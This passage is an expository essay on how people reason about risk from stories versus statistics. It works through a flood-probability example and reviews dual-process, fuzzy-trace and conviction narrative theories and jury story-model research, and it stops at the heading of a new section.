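# Stories and Statistics: How People Reason About Risk, and How to Present Predictions from Models

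## The claim, its terms and one worked risk estimate

Risk communication is the practice of telling people about harms that might happen to them. Doctors do it before operations, and weather services do it before storms. Public agencies and companies now also report predictions from statistical models, which use records about rivers, patients or borrowers to estimate a probability for one place or person. Researchers have long disagreed about how to present such information. A common answer is that people reason better from narratives than from lists of numbers and probabilities, because stories suit fast, intuitive thinking.

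Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues (2019) argue in *Characters matter* that the problem is one of language, because scientists describe hazards in probabilities and frequencies while most people describe their lives in stories with characters and plots. In *Storylines*, the climate modellers Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) propose describing floods and storms as sequences of events, partly because they think this is closer to how people perceive and respond to risk. In medicine, however, Bodemer and Gaissmaier argue in *Risk Communication in Health* that patients assess risks better from statistical evidence than from narratives.

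Anyone who publishes a model's numerical predictions has to decide, if only by default, whether to accept the claim. If it is right, giving a homeowner only the number is the least useful way to present the prediction, but if it is wrong, replacing the number with a story hides the model's only result. US officials estimated that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites this figure as a sign of how poorly people prepare for rare disasters, and attributes the problem partly to many people treating a 1% annual chance as too small to think about.

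### Narratives and labels

A narrative is an account of particular events linked by time and cause, usually with people in it. In *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) list the same three elements: causality, temporality and character. Character is the least essential. Shepherd and colleagues describe a cold front that left deep snow in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. Two days later, a warm front brought heavy rain, and the rain and meltwater together flooded two valleys and set off mudflows. This account has no people in it, but it is still a story because it has a sequence and a cause.

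People who say that stories work often don't say which kind of story they mean. One kind is the anecdote, a narrative about one real or invented case, offered as evidence about a risk. Bodemer and Gaissmaier imagine a woman of 53 whose doctor tells her that, over ten years, 5 of 2,000 women screened for breast cancer died of it, compared with 6 of 2,000 unscreened women. She is not convinced. On the way home she hears an anecdote from a neighbour, who says a mammogram caught her own cancer early. The woman then decides to book an appointment.

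A causal story links several given facts as causes and effects, as the Swiss account does. A scenario is a narrative about how future events might unfold. Climate researchers use "storyline" for both. Shepherd and colleagues deliberately attach no probability to either, and ask only whether the events are physically consistent and plausible. Researchers still use this approach, and *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* lists applications to floods, tropical cyclones, crop failures and droughts.

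A verbal label such as "likely", "rare" or "low risk" replaces a number with a word. Unlike a story, it describes no events, sequence or cause. "Flooding is unlikely" gives no more detail than "1%" and is less precise. Evidence about labels is therefore not evidence for or against stories, although people who advise others to "use plain language" tend to confuse the two.

### Statistical terms

Statistical information is a numerical summary of many cases, such as a rate, an average or a probability. A probability measures how likely an event is, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%. A 1% probability of a flood this year is easiest to read as a long-run share, meaning that 1 in 100 of a very large number of similar years would bring a flood. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the relevant group, before anything is known about the individual case. If 1 in 100 houses in a district floods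 in a typical year, an estimate for any house there starts from 1%, before anyone measures its height above the river.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(flood | evidence) = P(evidence | flood) × P(flood) ÷ P(evidence)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose, with invented figures, that a river alarm sounds in 80% of the years that bring a flood and in 5% of the years that do not. Floods occur in 1% of years, which is the base rate. The alarm then sounds in 5.75% of all years (0.8% with a flood and 4.95% without), and the chance of a flood in a year with an alarm is 0.8 ÷ 5.75, or about 14%. That is about fourteen times the base rate but still far below 80%. With natural frequencies, the same calculation uses counts. In every 10,000 years, the alarm sounds in 575, and 80 of those have a flood.

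Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many houses a 1% chance of flooding per year, across many rivers and many years, floods should happen in about 1% of those house-years. One storm can flood a whole street, so one bad year in one town is weak evidence about a model, and one flooded house is even weaker evidence.

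Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. The CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes objective numeracy, which is actual skill, from subjective numeracy, which is confidence in that skill. Bodemer and Gaissmaier describe a three-question test that includes estimating how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin tosses. Even in well-educated samples, only 16% to 25% answered all three questions correctly. A publisher therefore cannot count on readers to convert an annual risk into a thirty-year one.

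### Five meanings of "reason better"

Researchers who compare formats measure at least five different things, and any of them could pass for better reasoning:

- accurate judgement: the reader's own estimate of the risk comes close to what the evidence supports;
- comprehension: the reader can answer questions about the information while looking at it;
- memory: the reader can still recall it afterwards;
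- persuasion: the reader's beliefs or intentions move, usually in the direction the sender wanted;
- suitable action: the reader does something that fits both the size of the risk and the reader's own circumstances and values.

The last two are easy to confuse. Bodemer and Gaissmaier argue that whether a health decision is right depends on what the patient prefers and can tolerate. Likewise, a homeowner with large savings who understands the risk can reasonably decline insurance. A message that frightens a neighbour into buying an overpriced policy has persuaded the neighbour without improving the decision. Jessica Ancker, who studies how people understand health data, and her colleagues drew up a similar scheme for health numbers. As described in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, it separates perception, decision or intention, action, and memory. When someone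 calls a format effective, they ask what it is effective at.

A format can do well on one of these and badly on another, even when all the formats compared are numerical. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) introduces a large review of experiments on health statistics and concludes that no format is best for every purpose. People tend to judge a chance of "1 in 100" as larger than one of "1%", though the two are equal, and the "1 in" form makes it harder to see which of two risks is greater. Relative differences ("doubles the risk") change people's intentions more than a pair of absolute probabilities does, but people calculate more accurately from the absolute probabilities.

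Bodemer and Gaissmaier give an example of the harm this can do. A British drug safety committee announced that a newer contraceptive pill raised the risk of dangerous blood clots by 100%. The figure was correct, since the risk rose from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. It persuaded many women to stop taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

Whether stories help people reason better also depends on which of the five meanings of "better" is used. Freeman and colleagues gave 1,309 people the same facts about an invented drug, either as bullet points or as a first-person account of looking into it. Those who read the story remembered slightly more than those who read the bullet points, understood no more, and were less willing to license the drug.

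### The flood calculation

A model might give a house a 1% chance of flooding each year. In the United States, a flood with that annual chance is commonly known by the misleading name "100-year flood". The U.S. Geological Survey's page *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that 1,000 years of records should contain about ten such floods, and that the gaps between them could be 15 years or less, or 150 years or more. The agency now encourages people to state the annual probability instead.

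A buyer with a 30-year mortgage wants to know something else: the chance of at least one flood before the loan ends. The way in is through the dry years. The chance of getting through one year without a flood is 0.99. If the risk stays constant, and a flood in one year makes a flood in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of thirty dry years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, which comes to about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood is the remainder:

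1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

USGS gives homeowners this figure, as does *Flood Factor probabilities*, First Street's guide to its estimates for individual homes. Adding 1% thirty times would give 30%, or 0.3, which is the average number of floods per house. This is higher than the chance of at least one flood because some houses flood more than once.

The two percentages carry the same information but affect people differently. In six experiments with real money at stake, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people protected themselves more when they saw the risk added up over a long period. The effect did not fade as people made repeated choices and saw the results. "Numbers", like "stories", therefore covers more than one format.

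Both assumptions behind the 26% could be wrong. Hydrologists estimate the 1% flood by fitting a probability curve to each year's peak flow at a gauge, and a short record leaves a wide margin of error. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the 1% flood would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet, a range wide enough that the same ground floor could flood or stay dry. New paving, dams and shifts in climate also change the odds over time. Nayak, whose team analysed millions of US flood insurance claims, says in Society for Risk Analysis' *Research Sheds Light on Why the National Flood Insurance Program* (2025) that the government does not regularly update its flood maps, which omit most flooding from heavy rain. An error in the annual figure applies to every year of the loan. The thirty-year chance is 45% if the true annual chance is 2%, and 14% if it is 0.5%.

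### The same estimate in four forms

As a list of numbers, the estimate for this house could look like this:

- Chance of a flood in any one year: 1%
- Chance of at least one flood in 30 years: 26%
- Chance of no flood in 30 years: 74%
- Chance of two or more floods in 30 years: 4%
- Assumption: the risk stays the same and each year is independent

Only this version lets a reader compare the house with another one or weigh the price of insurance against the risk. But it omits how deep the flood would be, what it would ruin and what anyone could do beforehand. Depth alone could change the decision. First Street notes that a home may have a 50% annual chance of a shallow flood that damages only the yard and a 10% chance of a deeper one.

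An anecdote supplies some of that:

> Ruth Dolan bought the house next door in 2012. In her fourth spring there, the river flooded at night and filled her kitchen with two feet of water. She had no flood insurance, and the repairs took eleven months.

From Ruth Dolan's story, the reader learns what a flood does to a kitchen and that insurance might have been worth having. The story leaves out how often this happens, so the reader infers it from this one case without noticing. If the model is right, about three in four households with this risk will go thirty years without a flood. Hardly anyone would tell a story about one of those households, though it would be more typical than Ruth Dolan's.

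The causal story works on the facts of the site:

> The house stands on low ground upstream of a narrow road bridge. When warm rain falls on snow, the rain and the meltwater reach the river together. That much water cannot get under the bridge fast enough, so the river backs up and spreads across the field to the house.

Readers can use this causal story to identify remedies (a wider bridge, a raised doorstep) and warning signs, and someone who knows the place can object that the council replaced the bridge last year. But the story doesn't give the frequency of floods. It may also describe a mechanism that the model doesn't contain, since a probability curve fitted to peak flows doesn't represent the bridge. Some models come with a feature attribution, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. Turning that list into a causal story takes an extra step, because an input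 can raise a prediction without causing floods.

The scenario moves the events into the future:

> It is March 2041, and warm rain has been falling on snow for two days. At four in the morning the water reaches the back step. The road is already flooded, so the car stays where it is. By six the power is off.

The scenario for the house helps with planning, since a reader may think of moving the car early. Shepherd and colleagues offer a real case. From 1995, studies traced how a hurricane's surge would flood New York's subway. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, for about $550 million, without substantive flood defences, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it. But the studies also led transit staff to remove signal equipment from vulnerable tunnels before the storm, which arguably let most of the subway run again within a week. One city's history is not enough evidence that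 bare probabilities would have done worse. The scenario for the house also has a drawback, since every added detail makes that exact sequence less likely but easier to picture. A careless reader may even mistake the year 2041 for a forecast.

A publisher can combine the forms, for instance by printing the 26% above the scenario. Experiments can test whether readers then use the number.

### What different studies can show

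Experiments that randomly assign people to a story or a list come closest to isolating the effect of the format, provided the wording matches, which is hard to achieve. In the drug study by Freeman and colleagues, the list mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story named blindness among the side effects. The researchers suspect that this mismatch explains part of the change in people's decisions. Probability problems with a known right answer test accurate judgement directly, but the tasks may be quite unlike reading a letter about flood risk.

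Other experiments give people a statistic and an anecdote together and measure narrative bias, the shift in judged risk that the anecdote causes. The size of the shift depends on how people rate the risk. *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) found the strongest effect when people rated the risk without numbers, and that rating also best predicted what they intended to do. Some studies measure only feelings. Shanahan and colleagues had 90 Montana residents turn a dial as they listened to flood messages. This shows how the messages made them feel from second to second, but not whether their estimates of the risk improved.

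Meta-analyses pool many experiments and can detect small average effects, but they don't resolve the confusion over what "better" means. On persuasion, *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) cites reviews that favour narratives and a meta-analysis that favours statistics.

Surveys and field studies deal with real houses and real forecasts. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* surveyed homeowners in areas at risk of flooding, and 28% of respondents expected that a flood would never reach their home. This figure shows a gap between the estimated risk and what people believe, but not its cause. Clinical trials of decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment, come closest to measuring suitable action because the patients face the choice themselves. An aid usually combines numbers,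 pictures and sometimes patients' stories, so a trial seldom shows which part had the effect.

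## The dual-process explanation and what critics say of it

People who expect stories to work better than numbers usually rely on dual-process theory, the view that there are two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. De Neys notes in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023) that the idea is ancient and that a modern version has been prominent in research since the 1960s. Güss and Powell (2026) still rank it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. But psychologists have disputed it for more than twenty years, and some of their objections affect what it can explain about stories.

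### From two systems to a prediction about stories

The psychologist Seymour Epstein proposed that everyone has an experiential system and a rational system. The experiential system is quick and emotional, and represents the world in concrete images, metaphors and narratives. The rational system is slower, follows rules of evidence, and works with abstract symbols such as numbers. Epstein's description of the two systems therefore already separated narratives from numbers, and much of the popular claim about stories repeats that description.

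Keith Stanovich and Richard West later introduced the neutral names System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman made famous. In Kahneman's version, System 1 produces a person's first answer, which stands unless the person makes the effort to check it, and people often don't. Epstein thought both systems respond at the same time, so someone can know one thing and feel another.

Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, applied the division to judgements of danger. He and his colleagues used the term "affect heuristic" for the habit of judging a risk by the feeling it evokes. For instance, someone who dreads nuclear power tends to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low without weighing either. Berryessa and Caplan (2020), in *Cognitive and Affective Processing of Risk Information*, describe the contrast between "risk as analysis" and "risk as feelings". Analysis responds to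 probabilities and counts, while feelings respond more to what people can see or picture and may change little when the probability does.

For the house with a 1% annual chance of flooding, the theory predicts that Ruth Dolan's story should change a reader's judgement with little effort, because her flooded kitchen is something to picture and dread. A bare "1%" calls up no picture, and the reader has to work out what it means. An anecdote should therefore tend to outweigh a statistic, and more so when readers are in a hurry than when they stop to calculate.

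Dual-process theory gives a reason to expect stories to persuade, but also a reason to expect them to make judgements of risk less accurate. People who recommend stories tend to leave out the second consequence. Suppose a flood would cost $50,000. Weighted by its probability, that loss comes to $500 if the chance of a flood is 1% and $13,000 if it is 26%. But the flooded kitchen looks the same in both cases, so readers who go by the picture will feel about equally worried, although one risk is twenty-six times the other.

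The theory doesn't assign every number to the slow system. "One house in 100", for example, gives people a house to picture. If pictures drive feelings about risk, people should react differently to two equal numbers when one is easier to picture.

### Jelly beans and discharged patients

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, let people win $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. One bowl gave a 1-in-10 chance, and a larger bowl held more red beans but gave worse odds, such as 7 in 100. Choosing 7 in 100 cost a player an average of three cents per draw. *Innumeracy and incentives*, a later study of the same bias, reports that 61% of people still chose the larger bowl when it held 9 red beans in 100, and 40% did when it held 7.

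The players said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans to draw. Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006) compare this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. The bias was weaker, but still present, when drawing a red bean meant losing $1. People who made more of these poor choices also reported more gambling in real life, so the bias may not be limited to the laboratory.

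Ratio bias, as researchers call this effect, shows that a person can hold two conflicting judgements of the same chance. It is less clear whether the judgements come from two separate systems. *Methodological approach to ratio bias* explains that the effect seems to be strong evidence for two modes of thought because people follow their impressions while knowing better. But someone who weighs both the number of red beans and their proportion, in a single line of thought, would make the same mistakes. The share of people choosing the large bowl fell by a third when it held 7 red beans instead of 9. If people had considered only the number of red beans, this change should have made little difference, since both 7 and 9 are far more than 1. Defenders of two systems can call this a compromise between them, but the choices fit either explanation.

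The format of a risk estimate also affects the judgment of people who assess danger for a living. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether patients in a psychiatric hospital would harm someone after discharge. In one study, they told some clinicians that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to a "Mr Jones" would commit a violent act, and told others that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. 41% of those who read the count refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read the percentage.

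Slovic and colleagues attribute the gap to the more frightening images that counts evoke. This is plausible, since "20 out of every 100" describes twenty people who commit violence, whereas "a 20% chance" describes one man who probably won't. The experiment does not show which clinicians decided better, because a 20% risk doesn't by itself determine whether a patient should go home. It does mean that a publisher cannot treat counts as neutral, even though natural frequencies help people with Bayes' rule. They may help because they make it easy to see one group inside another (the nested-sets account).

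### The identifiable victim

Dual-process theory also predicts that deliberation will weaken an anecdote's effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested this with charitable giving in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). As The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%* describes, participants in four studies earned $5 for a short survey about their use of technology and could then donate some of the money. In one study, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

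Small and colleagues also tried to change how people thought before they gave. People who had first done some calculations gave Rokia $1.19 on average, and people who had first answered questions about their feelings gave $2.34. People who were taught about the tendency to favour a single victim also gave less to her, and they gave no more to the many other victims. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation removes sympathy for a single victim without creating any for the others. The result for the mixed version is awkward for someone presenting a risk, because it suggests that adding a statistic to an anecdote cancels most of the anecdote's effect.

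Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) tried to replicate these results in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no difference in favour of the identified victim. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of a public record of replications, lists their estimated effect size as 0.000. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, identifying the victim would account for about 0.3% of the variation in giving.

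Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) also failed to replicate a related and influential experiment by Kogut and Ritov. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, they report that 2,003 Americans recruited online were no more willing to help a single identified victim than a single unidentified one. Feldman, who worked on both replications and so is not a neutral judge, has listed other recent studies, and most of the effects they found are weak, absent or dependent on the situation. In one study, a photograph did raise donations, but in another, three adults attracted more help than one.

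The failed replications don't refute dual-process theory, which could be true even if Rokia's story did not increase donations. But if the effect is absent or tiny, deliberation has little to weaken, and the original finding is no longer evidence that deliberation weakens the effect.

### Whether the features go together

The definition of the two systems raises a more fundamental problem than any one experiment. System 1's operations are usually described as unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and System 2's as the opposite. Four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, but a theory of two types allows only two. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh argue that the features do not reliably occur together, and that researchers have assumed the division into two types without testing it.

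Melnikoff and Bargh use a well-known puzzle as an example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People usually think of 10 cents first as the price of the ball, but the ball costs 5 cents. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their analysis. The response is uncontrollable, like System 1, because nobody has found a way to make people think of a different number first. But it is also intentional, like System 2, because 10 cents occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. They say that many of the biases Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented show the same mixture.

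Reading a story also mixes automatic and deliberate thinking. People choose to read a novel, and following its plot can take days of concentration, but they may be unable to put a frightening scene out of mind. An actuary may see at a glance that a premium is too high. The claim that people process stories quickly and numbers slowly is therefore true only of some stories, some numbers and some readers.

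Pennycook, De Neys and other defenders of dual-process theory replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a version of the theory that its present supporters had already rejected. Melnikoff and Bargh answered with *The Insidious Number Two* (2018). Two of the defenders, Evans and Stanovich, had already set out a narrower theory in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). There they concede that some objections succeed against some theories, but complain that critics treat a whole family of theories as one. In their own version, Type 1 processes run by themselves and produce a default response, and Type 2 processes may then intervene. Type 2 processes differ in that they depend heavily on working memory (the small amount a person can hold in mind at once) and allow people to think through hypothetical cases. Speed, emotion and error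 may often go with one type or the other, but they don't define it.

This is a reasonable defence of dual-process theory, but it weakens the argument for stories. If Type 1 just means "runs by itself", nothing in the definition makes it narrative, emotional or bad at numbers. The claim that stories suit intuitive thinking then needs separate evidence that people understand stories with less working memory. Evans and Stanovich open their paper with some of their critics' sharpest remarks. In one, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticises dual-process theories for "the backwards development from precise theories to surrogates". That seems too harsh on Evans and Stanovich, but it applies to a good deal of advice on communication.

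### Fast answers that are right

Dual-process theorists long assumed that people's quick answers to statistical problems are usually wrong and that deliberation corrects them. De Neys, who signed the defence of the theory, has done much to undermine this assumption. He and Bence Bago asked people to answer each problem twice. People had to give the first answer before a short deadline while holding a pattern in memory, which left little capacity for deliberation. They could take their time over the second.

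One kind of problem sets a base rate against a description. Suppose a group contains 995 accountants and 5 boxers, and someone picked from it at random is strong. This person is probably still an accountant, because accountants outnumber boxers by 199 to 1. The description could reverse that only if strength were more than 199 times as common among boxers as among accountants. People whose final answer followed the base rate had often given the same answer under pressure, without needing to deliberate.

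In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys concludes that no kind of answer comes only from deliberation. On his account, people can have several intuitions about the same problem, including a sound statistical one, and they deliberate when the competing intuitions are about equally strong. This would also explain the behavior of the jelly-bean players, who evidently noticed the conflict. Their behavior is harder to explain if people go wrong because they never check their first answer.

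This evidence is limited, because a ratio of 995 to 5 is extreme and seeing which outcome it favors is much easier than calculating a probability. We shouldn't expect readers to sense that a flood alarm with an 80% detection rate means a 14% chance of a flood. But a homeowner may well sense, without doing any arithmetic, that 26% is a serious chance and 1% is a small one. Nothing in this research suggests that people can use numbers only through slow thinking.

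### Fuzzy-trace theory

Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, offers a different account of what people do with numbers. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) explains fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both a verbatim version of what they learn, with the exact words or figures, and a gist, which is the bottom-line meaning. People form both at once, but adults prefer to decide on the simplest gist that separates their options. Gist is intuitive, but it depends on what the person has understood, so it isn't a lazy shortcut.

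Her standard example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman devised. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and there are two programmes to choose from. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, and most people choose the certain option. But most people choose the gamble when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

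According to Reyna, people reduce the problem to "some" and "none". When the options are described as lives saved, they choose the certain programme because saving some people is better than perhaps saving none. They choose the gamble when the same options are described as deaths, because some people dying is worse than perhaps none dying.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* sets out an unusual prediction of this explanation. If the experimenter removes the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved, or in which nobody dies, the framing effect should disappear. Readers can fill the gap, so the arithmetic is unchanged, but the contrast between some and none is no longer on the page. If the experimenter removes the other part instead, the contrast stands out more and the effect should grow. The idea that intuition is biased does not, by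 itself, give a reason to expect either result.

The two theories also differ on how biases change with age. If biases come from a lack of reflection, they should shrink as children become better at reflecting, but Reyna reports that some grow. Young children who see the odds on a spinner and the prizes as toys choose roughly by expected value, which is each prize multiplied by its chance. The effect of describing a choice as gains or losses appears later and strengthens into adulthood. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* points out that experts rely on gist more than novices do, so expertise should strengthen such biases too.

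Reyna, Edelson and colleagues (2025) compared the theories on flu vaccination in *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*. They asked 722 students and 185 other adults to rate the vaccine's overall risks and benefits as none, low, medium or high, and to estimate the percentage chance of particular harms. The non-students also rated their own numeracy and took a three-question test of the tendency to check a first answer.

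Numeracy and reflection scores were not related to people's vaccination intentions or behaviour. If deliberate reasoning guides people towards vaccination, those with higher scores should have been keener on it. Background factors such as knowledge and access accounted for 14% of the variation in intentions among students and 57% among the others. Adding the gist questions raised these figures to 58% and 80%.

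These figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory. Some gist questions asked whether people agreed with statements such as "I feel fine now, so it is unnecessary to get the flu vaccine", which is close to asking whether they intend to get one. The study is also mainly correlational, and a three-question test taken by fewer than 200 people could miss a modest effect. A less prominent result may be more useful to anyone who publishes probabilities. On average, both groups called the vaccine's overall risk "low", but they put the chance of the particular harms at 16% and 18%. People's numerical estimates of a risk can fit poorly with their overall sense of it, and in this study the overall sense better predicted what they planned to do.

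Under fuzzy-trace theory, the gist the homeowner takes away matters more than the format. The homeowner may take "1% a year" to mean "practically never" and Ruth Dolan's story to mean "houses here flood". Neither is a good summary of a 26% chance over thirty years. A story or a number could do better if it left the homeowner with a gist like "probably won't happen, but likely enough to plan for".

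*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* classes fuzzy-trace theory as a variant of dual-process theory that divides thinking by meaning instead of effort. Like its rival, fuzzy-trace theory describes two kinds of thinking, but in it intuition can be the more mature kind. It also explains how particular wordings lead to particular errors.

### Conviction narrative theory

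In Reyna's theory, narratives are one of several sources of gist. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) gives narratives a much larger role under "radical uncertainty", where nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities. Tuckett and Milena Nikolic proposed an earlier version in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (2017). The theory also builds on explanation-based decision making, an account of how jurors turn evidence into a story.

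One of their examples is a widow who hears a noise at night. She looks for a story that explains it, such as a burglar or a cat. Once she settles on one, she uses it to imagine what would happen if she investigated, stayed in bed or fetched a baseball bat. Her feelings about these imagined futures lead her to choose one of the actions. She never assigns a probability to the burglar. In dual-process theory, feeling often replaces a calculation that the person should have done, but here there is no calculation to do, so the usual standard for calling her judgement biased doesn't apply.

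Part of the evidence comes from interviews with 52 experienced money managers, who consistently explained their investments through stories about companies. Johnson and colleagues accept that the interviews cannot prove how the managers actually thought. Their forecasting experiments provide more direct evidence. Without any news about a company, participants expected its share price to rise by 4.3% in two weeks. After good news they expected a rise of 10.1%, and after bad news a fall of 5.9%. The news was already public when they saw the price, so by standard financial theory it should not have changed their forecasts. The participants seem to have classed each company as good or bad and expected its story to continue in the same direction.

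Another experiment deals more directly with probabilities. Suppose a central bank has a 75% chance of raising interest rates, which would cut share prices by 8%, and a 25% chance of leaving rates alone, which would not change prices. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected fall of 6%. Someone who treats the likelier story as certain will expect 8%. Participants treated the likelier story as certain. Their forecasts changed when the researchers altered the effect of the likelier policy, but not when they altered the effect of the less likely one.

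The flood estimate has almost the same proportions. A homeowner who rounded a 26% chance down to zero would plan for thirty years without a flood. People may not ignore a less likely possibility when it is dangerous, since Johnson and colleagues cite research in which people kept such possibilities in mind. If that applies to floods, a scenario could help by making the danger clear enough for the reader to take the 26% into account, but the experiments on share prices cannot show whether it would.

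How much of this the theory covers is unclear. In one variation of the interest-rate experiment, participants received the probabilities, so they were not facing radical uncertainty. In *Narratives, probabilities, and the currency of thought*, their reply to commentators, Johnson and colleagues write that the theory explains little about decisions where the probabilities are known. They leave open whether people also think in narratives there. Two commentators, Newell and Szollosi, wondered whether the theory was "a theory of everything or nothing". Another commentary, *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility* (2023), disputes the idea that people settle on a single story. It argues that people keep considering several possibilities throughout a decision and benefit from doing so.

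Conviction narrative theory concerns decisions under radical uncertainty, where calibrated probabilities aren't available. If a model gives a house a calibrated 1% chance of flooding, the theory gives no reason to replace that number with a story. The theory is more relevant to what the model leaves out, such as whether the town will build a dam or pave the fields upstream. A story about those changes may be the best information available.

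### What the two systems explain

Berryessa and Caplan's own experiment shows how easily the two systems become labels for ratings. They asked 800 American adults to choose between four places to meet a driver. The walks were equally long, but the number of past pedestrian crashes differed, with 85 to the east, 67 to the north, 43 to the south and 21 to the west. Most participants saw these figures in one of nine formats, including tables, graphs and maps, while a control group saw no figures. All participants rated how likely a crash was and how bad each place made them feel. Berryessa and Caplan treated the likelihood ratings as System 2 and the feeling ratings as System 1. Both ratings predicted people's choices at every level of risk and in every format, which the researchers took as evidence of dual processing.

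The ratings show that people avoid places that seem dangerous and feel unpleasant. The questions about likelihood and feelings differ in subject, but a person can answer either one quickly or slowly, and neither measures effort or the use of working memory. Another result is easier to interpret. Participants set the safest place apart and treated the other three almost alike, a distinction Berryessa and Caplan call nearly "black and white". They did this even though crashes had been four times as common on the eastern route as on the western one, and only twice as common on the southern route as on the western. Fuzzy-trace theory, unlike a division into thought and feeling, predicts crude categories of this kind.

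The dual-process account explains the jelly bean result better. It accounts for why the feeling persists even when people know the odds, and Epstein predicted the result before running the experiment. The account is much weaker as a reason for telling stories. Saying that an anecdote persuades because it appeals to System 1 adds nothing if the only evidence that System 1 was involved is that the anecdote persuaded. A test would need to vary deliberation separately, for example by giving the same flood anecdote and the same 1% figure to some readers with plenty of time and others under a deadline. If the theory is right, the anecdote should raise the hurried readers' estimates more.

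## Experiments that present the same facts as a story and as a list

Researchers can test whether stories improve judgement by giving people the same facts in different forms and comparing their answers with the truth. The results conflict. In one experiment, people predicted marathon times most accurately when the facts were written as prose. In another, irrelevant clues in a detective story led many people to discard evidence they had already used.

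### Explanation-based decision making

The main theory behind these experiments comes from research on juries. Jurors hear the evidence out of order and with gaps, and what one statement means often depends on several others. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) proposes that jurors turn the evidence into a causal story about what happened. The judge tells them which verdicts are possible, and they choose the one that best matches their story. For example, a juror whose story has the defendant "pinned against a wall" must decide whether that counts as being unable to escape, which a plea of self-defence may require.

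Pennington and Hastie call this the story model. It is the legal version of a broader theory in which people first explain the evidence, then decide based on the explanation. Doctors and engineers do the same with other kinds of explanation, such as a mental model of a patient's condition or of a circuit. The theory differs from Bayes' rule, in which each new fact raises or lowers a running probability. In the story model, a fact has no fixed weight because its meaning depends on the story. A late-night walk, for example, could be part of a plan or just a habit.

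In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington describe how jurors judge such a story. Coverage (how much of the evidence the story accounts for) and coherence determine whether a juror accepts it. Coherence has three parts: consistency (the story contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes), plausibility (it fits what usually happens in the world) and completeness (no important part, such as a motive, is missing). Uniqueness, the absence of another coherent story, affects how confident the juror is in it.

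Their essay applies these terms to the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, the former American football star, for the murders of his ex-wife and Ronald Goldman. The prosecution told one story with a precise timetable, which accounted for the blood, the two gloves and Simpson's movements before his flight to Chicago. The defence attacked the story's consistency by pointing to small discrepancies between the forensic staff's accounts. It attacked the story's uniqueness by offering others, in which drug dealers had ordered the killings, a detective had planted blood, or the laboratory had contaminated the samples.

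Two of those stories also show how a narrative can change what a statistic implies. Much of the case rested on DNA matches, which experts reported as probabilities. If a detective planted Simpson's blood, the match could be correct and still not be evidence of his guilt. A causal story can therefore expose an assumption behind a statistic. However, Hastie and Pennington knew little about the jurors and call their account an interpretation after the fact, so the trial illustrates the story model but doesn't test it.

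The qualities that make a story acceptable also differ from those that make it probable. Consistency is reasonable to look for, because a true account must be consistent with the facts. Completeness is riskier, because a detail such as a motive makes a story more complete but is also one more thing that may be false. People who overlook this can commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed event more likely than a simpler one that includes it. None of the criteria directly measures how often something happens. The story of warm rain, melting snow and a narrow bridge would meet them all equally well whether the house floods once in ten years or once in five hundred.

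### One murder trial in two orders

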